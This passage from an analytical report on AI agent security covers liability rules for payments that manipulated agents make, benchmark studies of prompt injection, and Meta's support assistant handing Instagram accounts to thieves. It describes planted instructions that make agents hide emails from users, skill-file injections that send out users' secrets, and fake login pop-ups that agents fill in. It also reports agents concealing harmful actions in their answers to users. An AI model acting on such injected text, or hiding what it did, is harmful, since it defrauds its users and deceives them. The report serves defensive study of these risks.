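Regulation E is the American rule for debit cards and electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer gained nothing from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave her "access device" to, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make them. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* says an access device can be a card, a PIN or another means of starting a transfer.

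*Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, describes liability between a user and her bank as largely settled. It concludes that a user who gives her credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the resulting payments, even if an agent goes beyond what she intended, unless she had already told the bank she was withdrawing permission or the bank broke its own security procedures.

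A user whose credentials were stolen is much better off. CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explains that someone tricked into giving out account information has not "furnished" an access device, and that the bank is not allowed to hold her negligence against her. If a thief uses a banking password that an infostealer copied from her laptop, she therefore has a strong claim to a refund. If the thief gets her assistant to make the transfer instead, the bank can reply that she gave the assistant the password herself. She might argue that the thief really started the transfer, but the rule was not written for such a case. CBA, an association of American consumer banks, is less confident than Goodwin and calls the application of existing consumer rules to agents' payments uncertain.

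Credit cards come under a different rule, Regulation Z. Goodwin notes that a card payment is authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But cardholders can also dispute purchases that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. A developer whose agent bought the fake licence by credit card could dispute the charge because the key was worthless, without having to prove anything about hidden text. If the agent had paid in ether, she would have no card issuer to complain to.

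Some banks address liability for agents' transfers in their terms. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2026), updated in November, makes customers solely responsible for the instructions of any outside AI agent. Citibank will treat those instructions as authorised even if they conflict with what the customer told the agent, and it accepts no duty to investigate. However, Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank may not use an agreement to make consumers liable for more than Regulation E allows. For transfers covered by the regulation, Citibank's clause therefore should not change whether a deceived agent's transfer is legally unauthorised. If the transfer is legally authorised, the customer would bear the loss even without the clause.

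Banks are also restricting outside agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let them log in to customers' accounts or make transactions there. Bank of America is limiting access while it works out who is liable, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase is blocking outside agents too. These banks are acting as place managers, because a hidden instruction can't make an agent misuse an account it can't log in to. The banks also have a financial motive, since agents could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. Albu cites an estimate that paying 3 per cent on such deposits would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year.

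If the bank does not pay, the user can try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin sees the real legal risk in such disputes. According to PYMNTS, a New York enforcement attorney said at a banking conference in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would give providers, who are best placed to make agents harder to trick, a direct financial reason to do so. But the attorney was saying what should happen, and the statement does not settle whether an agent told to buy what a job required exceeded its instructions by buying a fake licence.

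### Britain and the European Union

RUSI applies the British rules to a case much like the plumber's invoice. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text giving new bank details, and the agent pays him. The owner has not clicked on anything or personally approved the payment.

One of the two ways to get the money back under British law is through the Payment Services Regulations 2017, which require banks to refund payments the payer did not consent to. Consent can be given in advance, so the bank may argue that the agent's owner consented when she set it up. She may reply that she agreed only to pay her suppliers, not a fraudster who hid a line of text in a bill. RUSI notes that permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is much narrower than permission to choose whom to pay, and that the rules do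 not make clear which permission a customer gives when she sets up an agent.

The alternative is a scheme, in force since October 2024, that reimburses victims who were tricked into sending a bank transfer themselves. It covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, so this owner would qualify. But it applies when a fraudster has manipulated, deceived or persuaded "a consumer", and here the fraudster deceived software. The owner may therefore be refused under both remedies, under the first because the payment counts as authorised and under this one because no person was deceived. The Treasury has consulted on agents' payments, according to Chargeflow, which handles payment disputes for merchants.

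A signed mandate could help establish whether the user consented to a payment, because it records what the user allowed. If the owner had authorised payments only to her suppliers' existing accounts, the mandate would be strong evidence that this payment went beyond her consent. But the bank could use the mandate to argue that she did consent if she had signed something as broad as "pay invoices below £1,000". AP2 sets out how to check mandates as evidence in a dispute, but it leaves the rules for deciding the dispute to others.

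The European Union's rules are much like Britain's, whose 2017 regulations put the EU's second Payment Services Directive into national law. The directive also treats a payment as authorised if the payer consented to it, so it is similarly open to dispute whether a customer authorised a payment that an agent made on a thief's instructions. The directive has no counterpart to the British reimbursement scheme, so a European customer who is found to have consented has fewer ways to recover the money. The EU's AI Act does not make up for this, since shopping agents are not among the uses it lists as high-risk, according to Chargeflow.

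These rules may hardly matter for a $3 licence, because few developers would take the time to dispute the charge, even if they noticed it and could work out which web page their agent had been reading. The bank and the agent's maker might then never learn of the fraud, and the page could stay up and trick other agents.

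## Tests of whether agents resist manipulation

Users may have to bear the loss when their agent pays a thief, so they need to know how easily a thief can manipulate it. Researchers try to measure this by attacking agents and reporting the attack success rate. One researcher found a rate of 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a browser and 100 per cent in a coding job. Neither rate is of much use to a reader who doesn't know how he measured it.

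### What a test counts

In a typical trial, an agent is given an ordinary job, and the material it has to read contains a planted instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. A user asks her assistant to check for urgent email. One message, disguised as marketing, tells the assistant to mark a reminder about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack succeeds if the assistant does this.

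The success rate depends on what testers count as an attempt. In the competition, participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them, and 8,648 of those succeeded. That is 3.2 per cent of attempts but 12.8 per cent of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues report the share of attempts, which is closer to what a thief would experience, since a thief can't discard failures in advance. In its test of the fake licence, Zscaler counted models rather than attempts.

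The rate also depends on the attacker's skill and persistence. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of the company's own model, Beam, against a weak attacker and a strong one. The weak attacker was a single fixed message, written as if it came from the user, which Reflection planted in emails, files and other material. Beam carried out the attacker's instruction in 3.1 per cent of 949 trials. The strong attacker was a program from Gray Swan that writes new injections and could make up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Few of its attempts worked, but in most scenarios at least one did.

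Finally, the rate depends on the task and on whether the agent can do it at all. In a second test, the model Nemotron 3 Ultra obeyed Reflection's fixed message in only 4.6 per cent of trials, but it completed just 22 per cent of the ordinary tasks without any attack. Reflection attributes the model's low rates partly to a failure to act.

### A competition with 464 attackers

Gray Swan ran the competition with AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and with the British and American governments' AI institutes. It offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools such as email and banking services, wrote code, or operated a computer through its screen. Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026.

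Participants' attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability did not explain the differences well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 had almost the same score on a difficult science exam, but the rate for Kimi K2 was 4.8 per cent. Across all the models, the correlation between exam score and attack success was weak and could have been due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think how a company trains its models matters more.

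In most scenarios an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer to the user showed no sign of it. The second condition lowers the rates considerably. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed the harmful action in only about 24 per cent of the cases in which it took it, so a success rate of 0.5 per cent implies that it took the action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro the figure was about 16 per cent. A thief who plans to use a stolen password for months would want the theft to stay hidden, but one who has received an irreversible payment may not care what the agent tells its user afterwards.

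In other ways the rules favoured the attackers, who saw the whole conversation between user and agent and knew the exact action they had to bring about. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because the rates are averages over participants of very different ability, and a few skilled people contributed disproportionately. A thief as good as the best participants could do better than the average even with less information.

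### From one try to two hundred

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest success rates in the competition, and to the 2 per cent rate at which Opus 4.5 took the harmful action.

| Success rate per try | At least one success in 20 tries | At least one success in 200 tries |
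|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 33% | 98% |
| 8.5% | 83% | over 99.9% |

Only attacks count as tries here, so the thousand ordinary emails an assistant might open in a week don't count as chances for it to fail.

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, at 0.5 per cent, and participants had spread their attempts evenly, about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken. In fact 24 did, and all the successful attacks were in the other 13, where an attacker's chances were better than average.

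The same pattern is clearer in results for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's own tests of an agent operating a graphical interface found that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, that rate would give a 98 per cent chance of at least one success within 20 attempts. The actual rate was 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts, or 57.1 per cent with the safeguards on. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Repeating an attack helps a great deal where the agent has a weakness the attacker can find, but very little otherwise.

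Attackers also learn, which makes later tries more likely to succeed. Successes against several models in the competition began to come faster after the first few thousand attempts, possibly because participants were reusing approaches that had worked. Once an attack has worked, its chance of working again is no longer 0.5 per cent. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. The formula can therefore overstate the danger to an agent doing a job where it is hard to fool, and badly understate the danger from a message that has already worked.

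### Safe in the browser, open to skill files

Newer models did much better in a browser test published in June 2026. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) built eight imitation websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service, and gave agents tasks of four to twelve actions. He wrote the injections by hand, based on descriptions of attacks with reported success rates of 42 to 98 per cent in earlier papers. No attack succeeded in 140 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

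Saban's result of no successful attacks in 140 trials puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the true success rate at 2.6 per cent. A model with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, like that of Opus 4.5 in the competition, would get through 140 trials without a successful attack about half the time, so the result does not show that these two models are harder to fool than Opus 4.5 was. The count also excludes trials on a bank task whose correct answer changed during the experiment. Including them gives two successful attacks in 158 trials, and in both the agent stopped work early.

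Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attacks even without cautious instructions from the developer. Saban gave it four different sets of standing instructions, one of which told it to follow any notices it saw on the page, and it ignored the attacks under all four. He infers that the resistance comes from the model's training, though there were only 24 runs across the four sets.

Saban thinks attacks that had worked so well in earlier papers now failed mainly because of their wording. Some of the earlier attackers were programs that tried many texts and learned from the results, and the most effective texts could be odd strings unlike anything a person would write. Handwritten attacks look more like the examples that companies use to train their models to refuse. The models had also changed. Saban cites Anthropic's browser test, in which the attack success rate fell from 49.36 per cent for Sonnet 4.5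 to 1.29 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. He had planned to run his attacks on an older Claude model used in earlier papers, which would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Anthropic had withdrawn it. He did try a simple automated attacker on the two new models, and it failed in all 100 runs, but it had only five tries at each combination of task and attack, compared with the 200 that Gray Swan's program had against Beam.

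The same two models did badly in the coding test, in which Saban planted harmful steps in skill files, such as sending the user's code or stored secrets to an outsider. A skill file tells a coding agent how to do a certain kind of job, often with commands to run, and programmers share these files much as they share code. Saban's most effective method worked on Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 trials, but his other two methods never worked, so the average was 33.3 per cent (40 of 120 trials). On GPT-5.4 the best method worked in 79 of 100 trials, and the average over six methods was 66.8 per cent.

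Saban concludes that companies have hardened their models mainly for the settings that researchers attack most. Many public tests cover injections in web pages and few cover those in skill files, so companies have had more web-page injections to train against. If he is right, a single success rate for a model means little without the setting in which it was measured.

The gap is too large to be chance, but the two tests differed in more than their setting. A web page is only something for the agent to read, but a skill file exists to give it instructions, so the agent can't simply refuse to follow them and has to judge whether its user would want each step. That is a harder problem, and it might remain even if companies trained agents on skill files as heavily as on web pages. Saban also scored the tests differently. A program looked for signs of the attacker's action in the browser test,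 while a language model judged the record of the session in the coding test.

Other results contradict a simple rule that agents are safe in browsers but not in coding. Coding was the hardest setting to attack in the competition, with a success rate of 2.5 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for agents operating a screen and 4.8 per cent for agents using tools. Opus 4.6 also resisted attacks in coding but not in a graphical interface. When Saban repeated another team's experiment on attacks that agents see in screenshots, agents attempted to follow harmful text in a web page's own content in 5 of 20 trials. These results still support his broader point that a model's resistance in one test doesn't carry over to the next. But resistance seems to depend on the kind of document and the style of attack at least as much as on whether the agent is browsing or coding.

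### Logging in on the wrong page

Most of the attacks so far involve a request that the user would plainly not want the agent to follow. *LoginTrap* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested a request that is normal on the web, which is to log in. The researchers copied 80 real web pages from travel, shopping and other sites, and added a pop-up to each with a reason to log in before continuing. The login button led to a page the researchers controlled. The agents had 1,175 ordinary tasks, such as finding or comparing information, and the pop-ups were written without knowledge of those tasks.

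On average, agents clicked the false login in 93 per cent of runs and entered the user's private data in 86 per cent, so they nearly always completed the form once they had clicked. Guo and colleagues suggest that persistence, normally useful in an agent, increased the harm because models that were good at finishing tasks also finished the login. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2 clicked about as often as the other two models but more often stopped before completing the form. The researchers attribute this to interrupted work rather than recognition of the fraud.

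Every one of the 80 pages worked against each of the four models within nine tries. This is unsurprising given the average success rate of 86 per cent, but it means that none of the pages resembled the competition scenarios that withstood hundreds of attempts. When GPT-4o ran in three different agent programs, the share of runs that ended with stolen data varied from 68 to 89 per cent, and a few pages failed against two of the programs. Guo and colleagues also tried defences, including warnings in the agent's instructions and supervision of its actions, which reduced the leaks but did not end them.

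The results probably overstate the danger to someone using a current assistant with a password manager. The four models tested, which also included Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, are all older than the best models of late 2026. The researchers had put invented private data in the background information for each task, so the agent already had it. A password manager that fills in each login only on the site it belongs to would not have filled in this form. Saban's browser test also included false requests for credentials, and Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted them, though there were few trials and the wording was not tailored to each page.

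Still, training against suspicious instructions may not solve the problem LoginTrap exposes. Many sites require a login, so an agent that always refused to log in would be of little use. To refuse correctly, an agent has to work out whether the task needs a login and whether the page belongs to the company it appears to. The fake $3 licence poses the same difficulty.

### Figures from the laboratories

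AI companies report their own tests in the system cards they publish with new models. The figures below are for models at least one version older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. According to Digital Applied (2026), the system card for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shows that an attacker that adapts its approach had a success rate of 0.41 per cent in coding. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 was 2.09 per cent. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 Sol, from the same month, gives robustness scores instead. The model scored 1.000 for connectors, which link it to outside services, and 0.910 for function calling, where it uses a developer's tools, according to the AI security company NeuralTrust. The competition allows a comparison between two generations of Google's models, because Dziemian and colleagues added Gemini 3 Pro when they reran successful attacks.

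| Model | Result | What the test measured | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29% | Anthropic's browser test, with several versions of each attack | Saban |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8%, then 78.6% | Graphical interface, one attempt and 200 attempts, no safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.41% | Coding, adaptive attacker, 200 attempts per scenario | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.910 | Robustness score for function calling, higher is better | NeuralTrust |
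| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | Attacks that had already succeeded against at least one model | Dziemian and colleagues |

These results cannot be used to rank the companies, because the tests differed. OpenAI's score of 0.910 means a 9 per cent success rate for attackers only if it is the plain share of attacks resisted, and the attacks were OpenAI's own. Gemini 3 Pro's 16 per cent comes from a collection made up entirely of attacks that had worked before, so it is not directly comparable with Fable 5's 0.41 per cent. On the same collection, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2.5 per cent of the time, five times its rate in the competition. Rates for one company's own models can differ nearly as much, as the two lines for Claude models in a browser and a graphical interface show.

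Comparisons between one company's successive models are more informative, and they mostly show progress. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 16 per cent was down from 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same attacks. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 better at resisting them than Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in Saban's test. It also reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result to date on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

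The results for Mythos 5 apply to Fable 5 too, because each pair of Fable and Mythos models is one underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains this for the November versions. The June figure of 0.41 per cent cannot be assumed to hold for Fable 5.2, however. One rate changed by a factor of 38 between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, and a new version could be worse than the one before. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a separate section on prompt injection among the contents of the newer model's card.

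### One model in many inboxes

A capable guardian has to notice an attack and interrupt it, but most of these tests measure only whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. An assistant that skips over a planted instruction without recognising it scores as well as one that stops and warns its user, though only the warning gives the user a reason to check other messages or report the sender. A low attack success rate is therefore good evidence that a thief will have trouble controlling the assistant, and weaker evidence that the assistant will protect its user from the thief in other ways.

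By that narrower standard, the best models are now hard to hijack in any single attempt. But a thief can practise on his own copy of a widely used assistant before he writes to anyone. Suppose he finds an injection that works after 200 tries. Suppose it then works half the time, as the successful attacks on Claude and GPT models did when Dziemian and colleagues reran them. If he sent it to 100,000 inboxes with the same assistant, it could hijack 50,000, although one would expect only 500 from a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt. The true number would be lower than 50,000, because inboxes and requests differ while the reruns repeated the original conversation exactly, and because the assistant's maker might block the message partway through.

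Using models from different companies gives less protection than one might hope. The attacks in the sample that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, also worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. Attacks on weak models seldom worked on strong ones, and none of those that had broken the Chinese model Qwen3 VL broke Opus 4.5. One participant made small changes to a single template to produce 63 successful attacks, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues see this as a sign of a weakness in how companies generally train models to follow instructions.

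Having a second model check the first one's actions gives an organisation less protection if the same attacks tend to fool both. If Opus 4.5 failed 0.5 per cent of the time and the checker 1 per cent, and their failures were unrelated, an attack would get past both once in 20,000 attempts. If 44 per cent of the attacks that fooled the first also fooled the second, it would happen about once in 450. A checker that never sees the attacker's text, or a filter built only to detect injections, may be less likely to fail on the same attacks.

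How much protection a low attack success rate offers also depends on what it costs the attacker to keep trying. Saban found nothing in 100 automated runs, which cost him about $10. A more determined search might also find nothing, but 2,000 runs at that price would cost about $200.

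## Meta's support assistant and the takeover of Instagram accounts

In the spring of 2026, thieves took over Instagram accounts by asking an AI assistant for access to them. The assistant belonged to Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and was meant to help people who were locked out. Victims did not need to have used an agent or trusted one with a password. EchoLeak and the Comet attacks were researchers' demonstrations, but thieves used this attack to take people's accounts, and Meta has confirmed the flaw that allowed it.

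### Help for people who are locked out

Complaints about lost accounts were growing before Meta had such an assistant. The Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Bipartisan Coalition Calling on Meta to Protect User Accounts* (2024) counts 185 complaints about social media lockouts in 2023, up from 50 in 2022. Many users turned to their state's attorney general because they had struggled to get help from Meta.

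Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reported that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30 per cent worldwide in a year, and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30 per cent in the United States and Canada, partly thanks to AI. The rise in the recovery rate is relative, so it could mean an increase from 40 to 53 per cent, for example. Meta did not give the number of hacks.

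On 19 March 2026 Meta began a wide release of its AI support assistant. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems "from start to finish" and typically respond in under five seconds. It could reset passwords on Facebook and would later do so on Instagram. Meta had also started offering it to people who could not log in to either service, at first in selected cases in the United States and Canada.

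In the same announcement, Meta claimed that a separate AI system, for enforcing its rules, could prevent account takeovers. In an early test, that system stopped a takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. A human reviewer might have considered each of these harmless on its own. Meta planned to introduce such systems over the next few years, so this one may not have been monitoring the accounts that thieves took in April and May.

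### How a stranger took an account

Instructions for taking over an account began to spread on several Telegram channels on 31 May, according to Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime. A video from pro-Iranian hackers showed the steps. The attacker first used a VPN, a service that routes internet traffic through another computer, to appear to be in or near the account owner's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant, and told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address. The attacker could then use the code to set a new password.

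The attacker therefore needed only the account's public username, a rough idea of where the owner lived and an email account of their own. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a report that the assistant relied on the requester's location to decide whether to help. Meta had written in December that its systems were better than ever at recognising users' devices and "familiar locations". But a public figure's home town is rarely secret, and a VPN makes a location easy to fake.

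The request was just as simple. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the thefts, describes a video in which the attacker writes "Just link my new email address", gives the username and the address, promises to send the code and thanks the assistant.

The hijacked accounts included the dormant Obama White House account and those of a senior US Space Force official and the beauty retailer Sephora. Hackers posted pro-Iranian images on the first two. They also said they had taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Collectors buy names made up of a few letters or a common word, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* puts some prices in six figures.

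It is less certain that every famous account was taken over this way. Meta spokesman Andy Stone disputed that the company's AI had helped hackers take over the accounts of world leaders, according to Android Central's *Meta AI was used to steal many high-profile Instagram accounts*. Meta's notices to two states and to users do not name any accounts, so the evidence that particular accounts were taken over this way is mostly the hackers' claims and the timing.

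Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work for Meta, told Reuters that she got her account back in five to ten minutes. Other victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human.

### Six weeks and up to 20,225 accounts

Meta's legal notices resolve most of the disagreements among early reports. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users in June, dates the possible abuse from 17 April to 31 May, a little over six weeks. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, called it "months-long". Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, cites Telegram messages seen by 404 Media, according to which the flaw had existed for several months. Meta's dates and the Telegram messages could both be right, since a flaw can exist for some time before anyone abuses it. Meta has the records of the password resets,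 so its dates are the best evidence of when the thefts happened, although it also has an interest in reporting a short period.

Meta found the flaw on 31 May, the day Krebs on Security says the instructions began to spread. Meta has not explained how it found the flaw, but the timing suggests that it learned of it from the hackers' publicity and that its own monitoring had missed it for six weeks.

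The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected in total, 30 of them in Maine. Whittaker wrote that "at least" that many people had had their accounts compromised, but Meta calls the figure an upper bound. Its *Incident Notification* (2026), the copy of its letter sent to Nebraska, counts users who had not turned on two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose account an unauthorised person had "likely" entered. Meta calls this an upper bound because the owners themselves may have made some of the resets. An owner who had lost access to her old mailbox, for example, could have benefited from the same flaw by giving the assistant a new address.

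Meta's records are consistent with at most 20,225 takeovers, and the number of confirmed thefts is unknown. The count excludes cases where a stranger changed someone's password but could not get into the account.

It is unclear from Maine's listing whether the total is worldwide or covers only the United States. Nebraska had 37 potentially affected users, which brings the total for the two states to 67. They have about one per cent of the American population, so if they were typical, the whole country would have about 6,700 such users and the remaining two-thirds would be abroad. This is a rough estimate, because thieves looking for valuable usernames may have found more in California than in Nebraska.

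Two-factor authentication, such as a code sent to the owner's phone, stopped the thieves. Meta told the states that a thief could log in only if the owner had not turned it on, and the hackers said their method failed against accounts that had it. Meta had a reason to play down the attack and the hackers had a reason to boast about it, so their agreement is good evidence. The Decoder had earlier reported that the thieves bypassed two-factor authentication entirely, and Tangermann that changing the email address let them complete it. These early reports may have mistaken the one-time code sent to the thief's own mailbox for a second factor.

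Sources disagree about when the attacks ended. Meta told the states that it had disabled the tool on 31 May and cancelled the outstanding reset links, and Stone announced on 1 June that the problem was resolved. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports that attacks continued after the announcement. Some of these victims may have been slow to notice an earlier theft, or thieves may have used another method.

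### The check that was missing

Meta told the states that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blamed a bug in "a separate code path" that kept the system from properly checking whether the email address someone gave matched the one on file for the account. When the addresses didn't match, the system should have refused the request, but it sent a password reset link.

Critics blamed the decision to give a chatbot this power at all. In Reuters' *Analysis-High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift called it a "foundational architecture failure" because the model could take privileged actions without matching access controls. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help and as vulnerable to persuasion as human support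 staff.

The attack shown in the videos supports Meta's explanation more than Goldin's, because it involved little persuasion. The thief made the kind of request the assistant was there to handle, without inventing an emergency or arguing with a refusal. Even a model that resisted all persuasion might have passed the request on if it had no information about which address was on file. Meta has not published enough about the system to show what information the model had. A working check in ordinary code would have stopped the thief however persuasive he was. The payment protocol AP2 also relies on ordinary code to verify a purchase.

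The critics still have a point about the design. The tool worked as intended only in the narrow sense that it handled the request as planned. Meta had connected a public chat to a process that could hand over an account within minutes, so a single bug was enough for a takeover. A second safeguard, such as messaging the old address and waiting a day, would have given some owners time to object. Wong received several reset messages before she lost her account. But a delay would also have slowed down help for people who really were locked out, and Meta built the assistant for them.

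The recovery system was a confused deputy. It had the authority to send a reset link for any account it served, and it used that authority for a stranger who had no right to the account. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file for much the same reason, since neither program checked whose permission it was acting on. The one-time code did not prevent the takeover because it proved only that the thief could read mail sent to the new address, not that the address belonged to the account's owner.

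Experts who spoke to Reuters classed the attack as prompt injection. The thief was the assistant's user and typed the request himself, so it was not indirect prompt injection. Direct prompt injection, in which a user words a message so that the model breaks its developer's rules, is also a poor fit. Willison (2026) thinks the attack hardly qualifies as prompt injection, and advises companies not to let a support bot complete an account takeover in one step. A filter for injected instructions would not have flagged the message, because an honest user with a new email address could have written the same one.

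### The same mistake in a web form

A web form that lacked the same check would have failed in the same way, as an earlier case without AI shows. In May 2023, GitLab, which makes software for storing and managing code, added an option to reset a password through a second email address. An attacker could send a specially formatted web request and have the reset email delivered to an address that GitLab had not verified, according to SC Media's *GitLab vulnerability risks account takeover via simple password reset*. The flaw had the highest possible severity score, 10 out of 10, and GitLab released a fix in January 2024.

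Two-factor authentication also gave some protection against GitLab's account takeover flaw, according to iTnews' *GitLab fixes account takeover vulnerability*. GitLab knew of no attacks when it released the fix, but by May 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had listed the flaw as exploited, according to GCVE's *CVE-2023-7028*.

The assistant made the attack possible for people with less technical skill. Exploiting GitLab's flaw took some knowledge of how web requests work, while the Instagram thieves needed only a VPN and a few sentences of plain English. An ordinary reset page might also have been harder to exploit, because it can simply send a link to the address on file, with no box for entering another. In a chat, people can ask for anything, so developers have to anticipate more kinds of request and make sure the underlying code blocks the wrong ones. This danger is not unique to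 AI, since GitLab's flaw also appeared when the company made account recovery more flexible.

### Deceived help desks

Human support staff also hand accounts to strangers. In July 2025 the American cleaning-products maker Clorox sued Cognizant, the IT company that ran its help desk. In the complaint, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025), Clorox alleges that a criminal phoned the desk, asked for Clorox network credentials and received them with "no authentication questions asked". Clorox says a recording proves this.

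Clorox had to shut down its systems, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand for weeks. It is seeking $380 million in total damages and puts the direct cost of repairs at $49 million, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Cognizant disputes responsibility. It told SecurityWeek that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it "reasonably performed", and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

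If Clorox's account is accurate, the caller and the Instagram thieves both got what they wanted simply by asking, because the check that should have stopped them did not happen. Replacing the assistant with people would therefore not have been enough to protect Instagram's users. The Clorox case also shows how much damage one mistake can do when the credentials give access to a company's whole network. Meta has said it does not know what information, if any, the Instagram thieves looked at, and nobody has published an estimate of the losses.

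Software repeats its mistakes more reliably than people do. A thief who phones a help desk has to find an employee who skips the security questions, and the next employee may ask them. Anyone who knew of the Instagram flaw could use it until Meta switched off the tool. If all 20,225 resets were thefts, they averaged about 450 a day. With that many thefts at a human help desk, at least one employee would probably have questioned why the Obama White House account was being linked to a stranger's email address. A language model could flag the same problem, but only if its developers gave it access to the relevant details and the ability to stop the process.

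These advantages of human staff are plausible but unmeasured. Neither Meta nor Cognizant has published how often its support gives an account to the wrong person, so the Instagram and Clorox cases do not show whether AI or human help desks are safer overall. People outside Meta also cannot tell how 20,225 compares with the number of Instagram accounts that thieves take in an ordinary six weeks. Meta stopped its mistake faster than a company could retrain a call centre, by disabling the tool for everyone on the day it found the flaw.

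### Victims who had no agent

In routine activity theory, the Instagram accounts were the targets and Meta's assistant was a guardian the thief had to get past, although Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Reuters that scammers who used to target people are now targeting agents. The accounts met all four of Felson and Clarke's criteria for a suitable target, which are value, visibility, inertia and access. A short username can be sold, and a dormant White House account gives a propagandist an audience. Usernames are public, a thief can take an account from anywhere without carrying anything, and the assistant was available at any hour.

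Meta gave the assistant a guardian's role by letting it help decide who got into an account. The assistant was present for every request, but it was not a capable guardian because the system behind it had only weak evidence, such as a location, for telling an owner from a thief. Without the email check, even a model that resisted every manipulation test could have let a thief into an account.

An Instagram user could lose her account without having spoken to Meta's assistant or knowing that it existed, whereas the forged plumber's invoice endangers only people who let an assistant pay their bills. Meta's notice to users recommended a strong, unique password, but that would not have protected her, because the thief replaced the password. Two-factor authentication would have protected her if she had already turned it on. The thief might also have reached her Facebook or Threads account if she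 had linked it to Instagram.

Meta was the place manager, and only Meta could remove the danger for everyone. It disabled the tool, made the owners of all potentially affected accounts pass a security check before logging in again, and began to review similar recovery systems across its services. It also had a financial reason to act. Reuters reports that Meta's shares fell by more than 5 per cent after the incident, although investors were already worried about its spending on AI.

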